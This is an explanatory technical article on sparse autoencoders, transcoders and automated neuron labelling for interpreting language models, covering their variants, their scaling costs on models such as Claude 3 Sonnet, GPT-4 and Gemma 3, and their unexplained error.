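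The two teams studied different parts of different models, and one relied mostly on a human reader while the other relied on a machine, so neither result is likely to be a quirk of its set-up. Neel Nanda, then an outside researcher, also reproduced the main findings of Bricken and colleagues on another one-layer model. In his autoencoder, only 4% of the latents could each be accounted for by a single neuron, another 4% took two to ten neurons, and the other 92% were spread over more. Anthropic concluded that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was "engineering rather than science".

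### What later versions repair

Much of that engineering has gone into the sparsity penalty, which has an obvious flaw. It is supposed to limit how many latents are active, but it also makes every active latent weaker. In the worked example, suppose the input is twice the first feature and the autoencoder is free to choose the activation $z_1$. The loss is

$$(2 - z_1)^2 + \lambda z_1,$$

which is lowest at $z_1 = 2 - \lambda/2$. If $\lambda$ is 0.4, the best activation is 1.8, although the true value is 2. Researchers call this shrinkage.

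Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, measured the shrinkage of activations in real autoencoders at OpenAI. They kept the same latents active on each token but recalculated their activations to give the best possible reconstruction. In autoencoders with the L1 penalty, the activations rose on average, as one would expect if they had been too small.

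*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early fix, the gated SAE, which divides the encoder's job between two parts. One part selects which latents are active and the other sets how strongly, and the penalty applies only to the first. The gated SAE needed about half as many active latents for a reconstruction of similar quality.

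Gao's team removed the penalty. Their TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the loss is just the reconstruction error. This stops the shrinkage and lets the researcher choose L0 directly instead of trying different values of $\lambda$, as the older version requires. The activations of a TopK autoencoder did not shift upward when the team recalculated them. Correcting the older version's activations closed only part of the gap between the two, so shrinkage was not the older version's only problem.

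Gao and colleagues also found that up to 90% of latents could die, or stop activating, without countermeasures. To prevent this, they started each latent with encoder weights that matched its decoder direction, and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones missed. In their largest autoencoder, only 7% of latents were dead.

One drawback of TopK, which its designers acknowledge, is that it uses exactly $k$ latents for every token, however much there is to represent. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) proposes BatchTopK, which instead keeps an average of $k$ latents per token across a batch. For example, if $k$ is 2 and a batch has two tokens, one with candidate activations of 5, 4 and 3 and the other with 2 and 1, TopK keeps 5 and 4 on the first token and 2 and 1 on the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, so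 the first token gets three latents and the second gets one. In practice, the number of active latents ranged from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so that the code for a token doesn't depend on which other tokens are in the batch.

A sparse autoencoder can also be trained with a threshold. In a JumpReLU autoencoder, each latent has its own threshold $\theta$, which sets activations below it to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. This avoids the trade-off in the toy models of superposition, where a ReLU could remove weak false alarms only by shrinking the true values too. With a threshold of 0.5, a JumpReLU removes a false alarm of 0.3 and keeps a true activation of 2 at 2.

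In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained these autoencoders with a penalty on the number of active latents. This is possible because the average count over many tokens changes smoothly with the threshold, even though a small change usually leaves the count for any one token the same. Across many tokens, a slightly higher threshold switches off a few latents that were only just active. The team estimated this average effect from activations close to the threshold. Researchers still have to find the right penalty strength by trial and error.

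None of these versions is clearly the best. On Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK for the same number of active latents. On the smaller Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU. However, it disrupted the model's predictions less than JumpReLU only at the sparsest setting, with 16 active latents per token.

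A better reconstruction also doesn't necessarily give researchers the explanation they want. Gao and colleagues note that an autoencoder with unlimited latents could rebuild everything with one active latent per token, by giving every possible activation vector its own direction. Its reconstruction would be perfect, but it would explain nothing. People who examined randomly chosen latents from gated, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders found them about equally interpretable.

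The choice of L0 can matter more than the choice of version. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a test on artificial data with 128 known features. A TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them with $k$ set to 20 but only 23.4% with $k$ set to 50, and nobody knows the right $k$ for a real language model.

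### Splitting, absorption and nested dictionaries

None of these changes addresses the problem of feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary can replace one general latent with several narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues noticed it in latents for base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. The dictionary with 512 latents had one for base64, while the dictionary with 4,096 had three, none of which covered base64 in general. One responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The third puzzled the team until they decoded the strings and found that it responded to base64 that encoded ordinary text. Splitting can still be informative, since few researchers would have thought to look for that third latent.

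Absorption is a more awkward form of the same thing. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one responded to female words, such as "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", because a separate latent responded to that name instead. A researcher who relied on the larger dictionary's female-word latent to detect female names would miss "Lily" without any warning.

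The sparsity penalty pushes the autoencoder to combine features into a single latent. Suppose the model represents "Lily" as the sum of a direction for female words and a direction for that particular name, each of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Two latents, one for each direction, would reconstruct it with activations of 1 each, for a total penalty of 2. A single latent that points along the sum reconstructs it just as well with an activation of about 1.41, so the penalty is lower. TopK has no such penalty, but using a single latent frees one of the $k$ places for another latent.

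Matryoshka autoencoders, which take their name from Russian nesting dolls, remove much of this incentive. The dictionary has an order, and the training divides it into nested parts of sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$. If $\hat{x}_{m}$ is the reconstruction that uses only the first $m$ latents, the main part of the loss is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{m_i} \rVert^2.$$

The first $m_1$ latents have to reconstruct the input as well as possible without the others. If this group includes the latent for female words but not the latent for "Lily", the female-words latent has to respond to "Lily" too, or the group's reconstruction gets worse.

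In artificial data with known general and specific features, an ordinary autoencoder's general latent did not activate whenever a specific one was active, while a Matryoshka autoencoder recovered both features. On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka autoencoders showed less absorption and were better at detecting and removing concepts, but their reconstructions were slightly worse and they took somewhat longer to train. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) builds on the method but finds that it does not completely remove these faults. Splitting and absorption also raise the question of whether an autoencoder's latents are the model's own features, because the latents it learns depend on the size of its dictionary.

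### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place in a model, but doesn't show how the model computed them. Suppose a researcher has one set of latents for the input to an MLP block and another for its output, and wants to know how the first produces the second. The path between them runs through thousands of ordinary neurons. Each neuron's nonlinearity responds to everything else in the input, so the strength of the connection between two latents changes from one input to the next.

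A transcoder gets round this by imitating the MLP block itself. It has the same encoder and decoder as a sparse autoencoder, and a similar penalty, but its target is different. It reads the block's input $x$ and learns to produce the block's output:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i, \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The result is a wider version of the block in which few units are active at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, show that connections between layers then become simple. If latent $i$ in an earlier transcoder has direction $d_i$, and latent $j$ in a later one has encoder weights $e_j$, the direct contribution of the first to the second on the same token is

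$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j).$$

Only $z_i$ depends on the text. The part in brackets is fixed once training ends, so it describes the connection for every input at once. (Contributions that pass through attention to another token need an extra term.)

The fixed weights can suggest what a latent does without running the model on any text. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, Dunefsky and colleagues calculated how strongly each token in the vocabulary would activate it directly. The top tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of eastern European surnames.

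This convenience doesn't seem to make the latents harder to interpret. The team mixed 50 random latents from a transcoder with 50 from a sparse autoencoder for the same layer of Pythia-410M, and judged them without knowing which were which. They found 41 of the transcoder's latents interpretable and 38 of the autoencoder's, a difference too small to mean much.

Transcoders carry a risk that autoencoders don't, because a transcoder replaces part of the model's computation with its own, while an autoencoder approximates a vector that the model produced. A transcoder could produce nearly the same outputs as the MLP block through a different computation, and a researcher who traced its connections would then be studying the transcoder's method instead of the model's. This concern is more pressing with cross-layer transcoders, which, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains, read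 the input of one MLP block and learn to predict contributions to the outputs of that block and all later ones.

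## What does it cost to apply autoencoders to a production model, and how much do they capture?

Bricken and colleagues tested their autoencoders on a language model with one layer and 512 neurons. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI applied the method to production models, and both got readable latents. Cost was a bigger problem than readability. A large company can afford a dictionary for one layer, but probably not dictionaries big enough to cover everything a model represents. Even the largest published dictionaries leave a substantial part of each activation unexplained.

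### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes three autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model. The autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and all three were trained on the residual stream halfway through the model. The team chose the residual stream partly because it has fewer entries than an MLP layer has neurons, so training takes less compute. They chose the middle layer because they expected to find abstract features there. Anthropic did not disclose the model's size.

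On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, meaning their squared error was at most 35% of the squared error from always guessing the average activation.

Much of the extra size went to dead latents, which never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the latents were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest dictionary was eight times the size of the middle one but had only a little over four times as many working latents, about 12 million. Some of the latents counted as dead may have been working, since a latent for something that occurs once in 50 million tokens would probably not activate in a sample of this size.

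Before the largest run, the team used smaller ones to find the best way to divide a given amount of computation between the number of latents in the dictionary and the number of training steps. The computation needed for a run is proportional to the product of the two, so for a fixed amount, a larger dictionary gets fewer steps. With the best split, the loss fell roughly as a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in computation reduced it by about the same proportion. As computation increased, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. These scaling laws predict the training loss, which the team used as a proxy because nobody has a direct measure of how well a dictionary explains a model.

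The best-known latent in the largest dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. The team had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, score how well the text matched that description for about 1,000 of the latent's activations. The strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones were also on references to similar bridges and other tourist attractions. The latent also responded to the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages and to pictures of the bridge, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on text.

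The team then steered the model by fixing this latent's activation at ten times the highest value they had observed in the sample, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This is good evidence that the direction means roughly what the label suggests, but weaker evidence about what it does at ordinary strengths, because the fixed value was so far above any that text had produced.

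A latent for errors in code passed a more demanding set of tests. It activated on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme and on divisions by zero, but not on misspelt English. When the team increased its activation on correct code, the model produced a false error message. When they set its activation well below zero on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug.

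Templeton and colleagues picked these examples because they were easy to interpret. For a fairer comparison, they had Claude 3 Opus describe 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, then predict their activations from the descriptions. Its predictions were significantly more accurate for the latents. The latents also didn't simply duplicate neurons. For 82% of the latents the team checked, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent.

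OpenAI's largest autoencoder had 16 million latents. Gao and colleagues trained it on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, taken from a layer five sixths of the way through the model. They then replaced the model's real activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions. This raised GPT-4's prediction loss to the level they would expect from a model trained with 10% of the computation, so studying only what the autoencoder captures is in effect studying a noticeably weaker model.

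The measure that Bricken's team used compares the damage from using an autoencoder's reconstructions with the damage from deleting the activations altogether. By this measure, the same autoencoder avoids 98.2% of the damage. But even a poor reconstruction would score well, because deleting the residual stream removes everything the model has computed up to that layer.

Gao's team also acknowledged that many of the activations they sampled at random, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single meaning. They hoped that better methods and larger dictionaries would fix this. But in the GPT-4 family, larger language models needed larger autoencoders to reach the same reconstruction error with the same number of active latents.

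### Covering every layer

Each of these dictionaries describes one place in one version of one model. The Sonnet dictionaries are for the version Anthropic released in March 2024. They don't describe that model's other layers, and a successor trained from scratch would need new dictionaries.

Google DeepMind has tried to cover whole models with *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a collection of autoencoders and transcoders for Gemma 3, a family of five open models with between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. To produce it, the company stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters. The models have about 44 billion parameters in total, so the tools for explaining them have more than twenty times as many.

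That figure is higher than one complete description would require, because the collection has several dictionaries for each place. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper on the release, lists three places in every layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. The dictionaries for every layer come in two sizes, with about 16,000 and 260,000 latents. Dictionaries with a million latents were available only for the residual stream, at four layers of each model.

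The collection also includes separate dictionaries for the chat versions of the models. The team saved some work by starting from the base models' dictionaries and training them further on conversations. When a model's training changes, its dictionaries therefore don't always have to be trained from scratch, as long as the new version is close to the old one.

Storing the activations used to train autoencoders across a whole model can take petabytes. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) reports autoencoders with about a million latents for three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a moderately sized mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each activation vector has 2,048 entries, and each autoencoder was trained on about 3.2 billion tokens. At two bytes per entry, the activations for one layer would take up 13 terabytes. Storing the same amount for three places in each of the model's 48 layers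 would take about 1.9 petabytes.

The autoencoders are also large. An autoencoder with a million latents has 2,048 encoder weights and 2,048 decoder weights per latent, or 4.3 billion in all. A set for the residual stream at every layer would have about 206 billion parameters, nearly seven times as many as the language model.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers all layers of seven Qwen models, including this one, but with much smaller dictionaries. The table compares the published runs.

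| Language model | Places covered | Latents per dictionary | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | One layer | 1, 4 and 34 million | Templeton and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | One layer | 16 million | Gao and colleagues |
| Gemma 3, five sizes | Three places in every layer | 16,000 and 260,000; up to 1 million at four layers | McDougall and colleagues |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | All 48 layers | 33,000 and 130,000 | *Qwen-Scope* |
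| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Three layers | 1 million | *SAE Interprets MoE* |

The newer projects in the table cover more layers than the 2024 ones but use far fewer latents per dictionary. The number of latents limits which concepts a dictionary can include.

### Rare concepts

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the boroughs of London and name dozens of streets in many of them. Yet Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs when they searched their largest dictionary. They gave the model each borough's name and took the five latents that activated most strongly. Claude described each latent, and a person judged whether any description singled out the borough. This method could miss a latent that ranked below fifth or was poorly described, so the true share may be somewhat higher.

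The team then asked what determines whether a concept gets a latent. They took between 100 and 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruit and vegetables) and counted how often each name appeared in text like the autoencoder's training data. Common concepts nearly always had a latent, and rare ones usually did not. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and the frequency cut-off was similar in all four categories.

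In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. The largest dictionary had about 12 million working latents, so that frequency was slightly below one mention in 12 million tokens. By this rule, a dictionary would need around a billion working latents to have a 50% chance of including one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

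Such a dictionary would need more training data as well as more latents. If the autoencoder has to see each concept a certain number of times to learn it, the number of training tokens must grow in proportion to the number of latents. Computation depends on the product of the two, so it would grow with the square of the number of latents. Going from 12 million working latents to a billion would take about 7,000 times as much computation. Gao and colleagues found that on GPT-4 the number of tokens an autoencoder needed grew more slowly, as the 0.65th power of its size. At that rate, the same increase in latents would take about 1,500 times as much computation, but they expect this relation to break down for very large dictionaries because each latent would get too few examples.

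Templeton and colleagues think Sonnet probably has orders of magnitude more features than their dictionaries contain, even in the one layer they studied. They also think that finding every feature in every layer would take much more computation than training the model did, and they write that "this won't be tenable." This is a judgment, since they have no estimate of how many features there are. But the arithmetic above makes it plausible, especially since that arithmetic covers only one layer.

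Both teams suggest reducing the compute needed by building the autoencoder itself as a mixture of experts, so that each token would involve only part of the dictionary. Choosing the autoencoder's training text by subject might also help. Templeton's team trained their autoencoders on text much like Sonnet's own training text, so they couldn't tell which of the two made common concepts easier to find. If it was the autoencoders' text, researchers interested in, say, biological weapons could get rare latents on that subject by training an autoencoder on more text about it.

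A reconstruction can still capture a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. But a researcher looking for New York City would have to know to look for that combination, which is the same difficulty that mixed neurons pose.

### Features that are not single directions

The rule about rare concepts assumes that each new latent goes to a new concept, which may not hold if some features need more than one direction to describe. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week around one circle and the months around another. Each circle takes up two dimensions, so no single direction describes it. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calculations such as working out which day comes two days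 after Monday.

Researchers call a curved shape like this a feature manifold. An autoencoder can lower its sparsity penalty by using many latents for one such feature. Suppose that the activations for a feature lie on a circle of radius 1. Four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, are enough to rebuild any point exactly. But the penalty is lower when a latent points straight at the input, as in the example of "Lily". Averaged over the circle, the total activation, and with it the penalty, falls from 1.27 with four evenly spaced latents to 1.05 with eight and 1.01 with 24.

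Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, work out what this could do to a large dictionary. They treat training as a decision about how to share out $N$ latents among features. The $i$-th most common feature occurs with probability $p_i$, and the loss on a feature that has $n$ latents is $L(n)$, where

$$p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}, \qquad L(n) \propto n^{-\beta}.$$

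A large $\alpha$ means that rare features are much rarer than common ones. A small $\beta$ means that extra latents keep lowering the loss on the same feature, slowly but for a long time. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary. If $\beta$ is smaller, common features keep absorbing latents, and the number of features covered is only

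$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for instance, ten times as many latents would cover only five times as many features. A single curved feature can take up most of the latents. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved and every other feature needed one latent, a dictionary of 100 million latents covered 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real autoencoders behave this way, and their own experiments suggest that they may not. Autoencoders trained on hollow spheres kept improving as latents were added, in some cases beyond 10,000. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if a feature could be weak or strong, the autoencoders stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. This is probably because a simple encoder can use a threshold to pick out a narrow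 arc of a circle only if all the points are equally far from the centre. Otherwise, a strong example from outside the arc can also pass the threshold.

The team also looked for crowding in real dictionaries. If many latents shared one curve, their directions would be nearly identical. The team found few latents like this in the first Gemma Scope collection, which Google DeepMind released in 2024 for Gemma 2. In the dictionary they examined more closely, each of these latents was paired with a dead one.

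The results on Sonnet support the same conclusion. The cut-off for rare concepts kept pace with the number of working latents in all three dictionaries, which would be surprising if most of the new latents were going to old features. So the worst case in this theory probably hadn't occurred by 12 million working latents, though it could in larger dictionaries.

Curved features can be hard to interpret even when they don't use up many latents. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found smooth curves and surfaces for age, temperature and colour in Llama 3.1 8B. An autoencoder could describe such a shape neatly with a small group of latents that always activate together, or with a series of latents that each cover one part of it. In practice, they found a mixture of the two with many overlapping latents, which they call dilution. The reconstruction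 can still be good, but someone who reads the latents one at a time sees only fragments and may never notice the curve. Bhalla and colleagues recommend looking for groups of latents that tend to activate together or exclude one another, and interpreting each group as a whole.

Some of these curves may be less continuous than they look. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the points between two days on the weekday circle in Llama 3.1 8B mean anything. When they moved the model's activations steadily around the circle at an early layer, its behaviour changed in seven steps, barely changing near each day and changing quickly in between. They also tested whether the space between Tuesday and Wednesday represents the time of day. Mentioning a time moved the activation by at most 6.3° along the circle, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart, and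 mentioning rain moved it about as much. Steering along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted.

Bhalla's team saw smooth changes when they steered from one day to the next, but they worked with a later layer. Gupta and colleagues also got a smoother response near the end of the model, where they expect the activations to reflect the coming output more than the concept. If the early-layer result is right, seven latents, one for each day, would be a reasonable description of the weekday circle. The same may not be true of temperature or age, which are continuous.

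### What stays unexplained

A larger dictionary should leave less of each activation unexplained, and it does, but with diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the errors of their GPT-4 autoencoders. For a dictionary with $n$ latents, of which $k$ are active on each token, the unexplained share of the variance is about

$$e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}.$$

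The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second doesn't depend on $n$. With 128 active latents, the formula gives 23% unexplained for a dictionary of 16 million latents, 20% for a billion, and 18% for an infinite one. Doubling the number of active latents to 256 lowers the last figure only to 17%. All but the first of these figures are extrapolations, since the largest dictionary had 16 million latents. Gao's team had not expected such a floor. They suggest that activations may contain some unstructured noise, or structure that autoencoders can't represent.

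The unexplained share also depends on the layer. For the three layers in *SAE Interprets MoE*, it was 13% near the start of the model, 25% in the middle and 8% near the end. The middle layers, where Templeton and colleagues expected the most interesting features, seem to be the hardest to rebuild.

Even these percentages can overstate how much an autoencoder captures. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) separates the effect of a few extremely large activations from the rest, which it calls content. For one Gemma Scope dictionary at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the unexplained share was 24% overall but 30% for content. At layer 6, the two figures differed by only about one percentage point.

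The same unexplained share can harm a model's predictions more in some parts of a layer than in others. In Gemma 3, autoencoders left about the same share unexplained in the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output, but replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction hurt predictions more than replacing either of the other two. The residual stream carries the results of every earlier layer, so an error there affects more of the information the model uses.

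In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined what the error consists of. If it consisted only of features the dictionary had not yet learned, larger dictionaries would eventually remove it. The error should then also be easy to predict from the original activation, because a missing feature is a direction in the activation, and a simple linear formula can measure how strongly that direction is present.

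They fitted the best linear formula of this kind for hundreds of dictionaries on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. It predicted about half of the error, ranging from 15% to 72% depending on the dictionary. This was more than they had expected and is mildly encouraging, because the predictable half could include features that larger dictionaries would learn.

The other half of the error, which the formula could not predict, is more worrying. In the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, it stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active latents was the same. In other layers it fell slightly. Engels and colleagues suspect that much of it isn't made of simple features, in which case adding latents would never remove it.

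To test this, they trained a new autoencoder on each of the two parts of one dictionary's error. The autoencoder for the unpredictable part left 59% of it unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. Both differences match the prediction, but they are small and come from a single dictionary. The constant error across many dictionary sizes is stronger evidence.

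Better encoders didn't help much either. Replacing the usual one-pass encoder with a slower method that chooses latents step by step reduced the total error by 3% to 5%, but hardly changed the unpredictable part.

The unpredictable part of the error also affects the model's predictions, so researchers can't dismiss it as noise. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back into the reconstruction, the predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. Autoencoders of different sizes also tend to make errors on the same tokens, so if a small one reconstructs a passage badly, a large one probably will too.

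### Following a computation across layers

A dictionary shows which latents are active at one place in a model, but most questions about a model's behaviour involve several layers. Anthropic developed attribution graphs to trace how a model reaches a particular prediction. Researchers first replace the MLP blocks with transcoders and run the model on a prompt. They then calculate how much each active latent contributes to later latents and to the predicted token, remove the latents that make little difference, and draw the rest as a diagram with arrows between them.

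The calculation is simple only because researchers hold the attention patterns fixed at their values for that prompt. An attribution graph can therefore show that information moved from one word to another, but not why attention moved it. Engels and colleagues point out that researchers also have to include large reconstruction error terms alongside the latents in this kind of analysis, and arrows from those terms don't explain anything.

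Using separate transcoders for each layer might also leave a graph with several near-copies of the same latent. Templeton and colleagues suspect that large models often spread one feature over several layers, since training has little reason to keep it in one. Cross-layer transcoders avoid this duplication because a single latent can contribute to the outputs of many layers. McDougall and colleagues compared the two kinds on a prompt that stops partway through an abbreviation for "National Data Authority". In Gemma 3 1B, the cross-layer version needed fewer latents to account for the same share of the influence on the model's prediction.

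A cross-layer transcoder needs a separate set of decoder weights for every layer that a latent can write to. The 1-billion-parameter model has 26 layers, so it has 351 pairs of a layer to read from and a layer to write to. The 27-billion-parameter model has 62 layers and 1,953 pairs. McDougall's team reduced the computation by skipping inactive latents, but the weights still have to fit in memory, so the team had to split them across many chips. They released cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For the three larger models, they trained a related tool that connects just four layers.

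## Can language models label millions of neurons and features?

A sparse autoencoder gives researchers more units to read than they had before. At ten minutes each, the 34 million latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would take one person about 2,800 working years, or about 1,000 without the dead ones. Those latents cover only one layer, whereas all the neurons in GPT-2 XL would take 26 working years. A dictionary of that size is therefore useful only if a machine can read it. Language models can now label latents fairly cheaply, but checking whether the labels are right is much harder.

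### How GPT-4 labels a neuron

Most automatic labelling builds on the method that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI applied to GPT-2 XL in 2023. GPT-4 wrote descriptions of neurons and then predicted the neurons' activations from those descriptions. Cunningham's team later adapted the method for sparse autoencoder latents.

The team ran 60,000 passages of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and recorded how strongly every neuron responded to every token. They then showed GPT-4 the five passages with a neuron's highest activations, as Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*. Each passage listed every token next to its activation. GPT-4 answered with a short description, such as "years, specifically four-digit years".

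To test the description, GPT-4 read it alongside some other passages, this time without activations, and predicted the activation on each token as a number from 0 to 10. The team weighted each number by the probability that GPT-4 gave it. If GPT-4 gave 10 a probability of 70% and 0 a probability of 30%, for instance, the prediction was 7. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted activations $s$ and the real ones $a$:

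$$\text{score} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(s, a)}{\sigma_s\,\sigma_a},$$

where $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Half of the scoring passages contained very high activations and half were random, because most neurons activate too rarely for a purely random sample to reveal much.

A good correlation shows that the description fits the neuron's activations, but not that it captures what the neuron contributes to the model. OpenAI therefore also tried replacing the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones while GPT-2 XL was running. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in their course notes *Automated Interpretability*, give the score for this test as

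$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{predicted}}}{D_{\text{average}}}.$$

Here $D_{\text{predicted}}$ is how far the model's output shifts when the predicted activations replace the real ones, and $D_{\text{average}}$ is how far it shifts when the neuron stays at its average. If the predicted activations cause a fifth of the shift that the average does, the score is 0.8. The test took too much computation to run on every neuron, so the team mostly relied on the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. They also checked that people preferred the descriptions with higher scores.

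### Are the labels bad, or the neurons?

OpenAI labelled all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 labels, well under 1% of the total, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. Most of the neurons with good labels were not very interesting. Scores also fell in later layers and in larger models, which is unfortunate because larger models most need automatic labels.

A low score can mean that GPT-4 missed a neuron's meaning or that the neuron has no simple meaning to find. GPT-4 deserves some of the blame, since people wrote better descriptions than it did. But Lee's team found that a clearer prompt didn't help it much. They replaced the long lists of tokens and activations with ordinary text, followed by a list of the tokens that had activated the neuron most. With the weaker GPT-3.5 writing the descriptions, the average score on random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4 it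 went from 0.121 to 0.124, which is within the margin of error. (The new prompt was still worth having, because it used less than half as many tokens.)

Language models label units quite well when a simple answer exists. Atkinson and Feucht describe a related method called SASC. Its designers tested it on artificial units, each built to respond to a known concept such as sarcasm. It recovered 88% of the concepts, and about 67% when the designers added a lot of noise to the units or restricted the text it could search. The text came from the same dataset as the concepts, which probably made the test easier than labelling a real neuron.

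OpenAI also looked for directions that would be easier to describe than neurons. The team picked a random direction in the activations of layer 10 and had GPT-4 describe it and predict its activations. They then kept the predictions fixed, adjusted the direction so that its real activations matched them better, and repeated the process. The resulting directions scored 0.72 on average, compared with 0.15 for the neurons in that layer. This suggests that the choice of unit matters more than GPT-4's skill. But the search changes each direction to fit its description, so it could easily produce directions that GPT-2 XL doesn't use.

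### Testing the best labels

OpenAI's labels that scored at least 0.8 should be its most reliable. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of these labels. They had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words or phrases that fitted each label, and checked whether the neuron activated on them. They also searched a large body of text for phrases that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those phrases fitted the label.

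The neurons activated on only 64% of the phrases that fitted their labels, and only 50% of the phrases that activated them fitted the labels. The neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another, and it also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia. Combining the two percentages gives an average F1 of 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with random neurons, so the labels do contain real information. But among these 300 neurons, higher GPT-4 scores did not correspond to higher F1 scores, with a correlation of $-0.1$ between the two.

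The test is strict, because it counts any activation above zero, however weak. But the gap between GPT-4's scores and these results also has a simple statistical explanation. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" and has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong. To notice, the scoring procedure would need a passage containing "2001", and only its five random passages could supply one. If a share $q$ of all passages contain "2001", the chance of this is

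$$1 - (1 - q)^5 \approx 5q.$$

If one passage in 10,000 contains it, the procedure will miss the mistake 99.95% of the time, and the label can get a perfect score.

Huang's team also tested whether the labels help to find neurons that affect what the model does. In one example, they run the model on the prompt "The year after 2023 is" but give a neuron the activation it has when the prompt mentions 2000 instead. If the neuron represents the year, the model should answer 2001. The team ran tests like this on groups of neurons with labels about numbers, verbs, times or places. These labels make up 27% of the total.

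On most tasks, replacing the activations of neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as replacing those of neurons chosen at random. Labels for numbers did somewhat better than chance. Choosing neurons whose activations closely tracked the concept in the test sentences produced far larger effects, so the layers did contain neurons that mattered, but choosing by label mostly missed them. Even then, producing these effects took groups of hundreds of neurons, and the team never found a task where changing one neuron changed the answer in the expected way.

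Huang and colleagues also question whether everyday language is precise enough for labelling neurons. More than 30% of the labels contain the words "related to", and it's hard to say what would count as a mistake in a label like "mentions of pizza and related food items". Another label reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", and it's unclear whether that includes question marks. They suggest using a programming language instead. This would make the meaning of each label precise, but a short program probably couldn't recognise some concepts, such as sarcasm.

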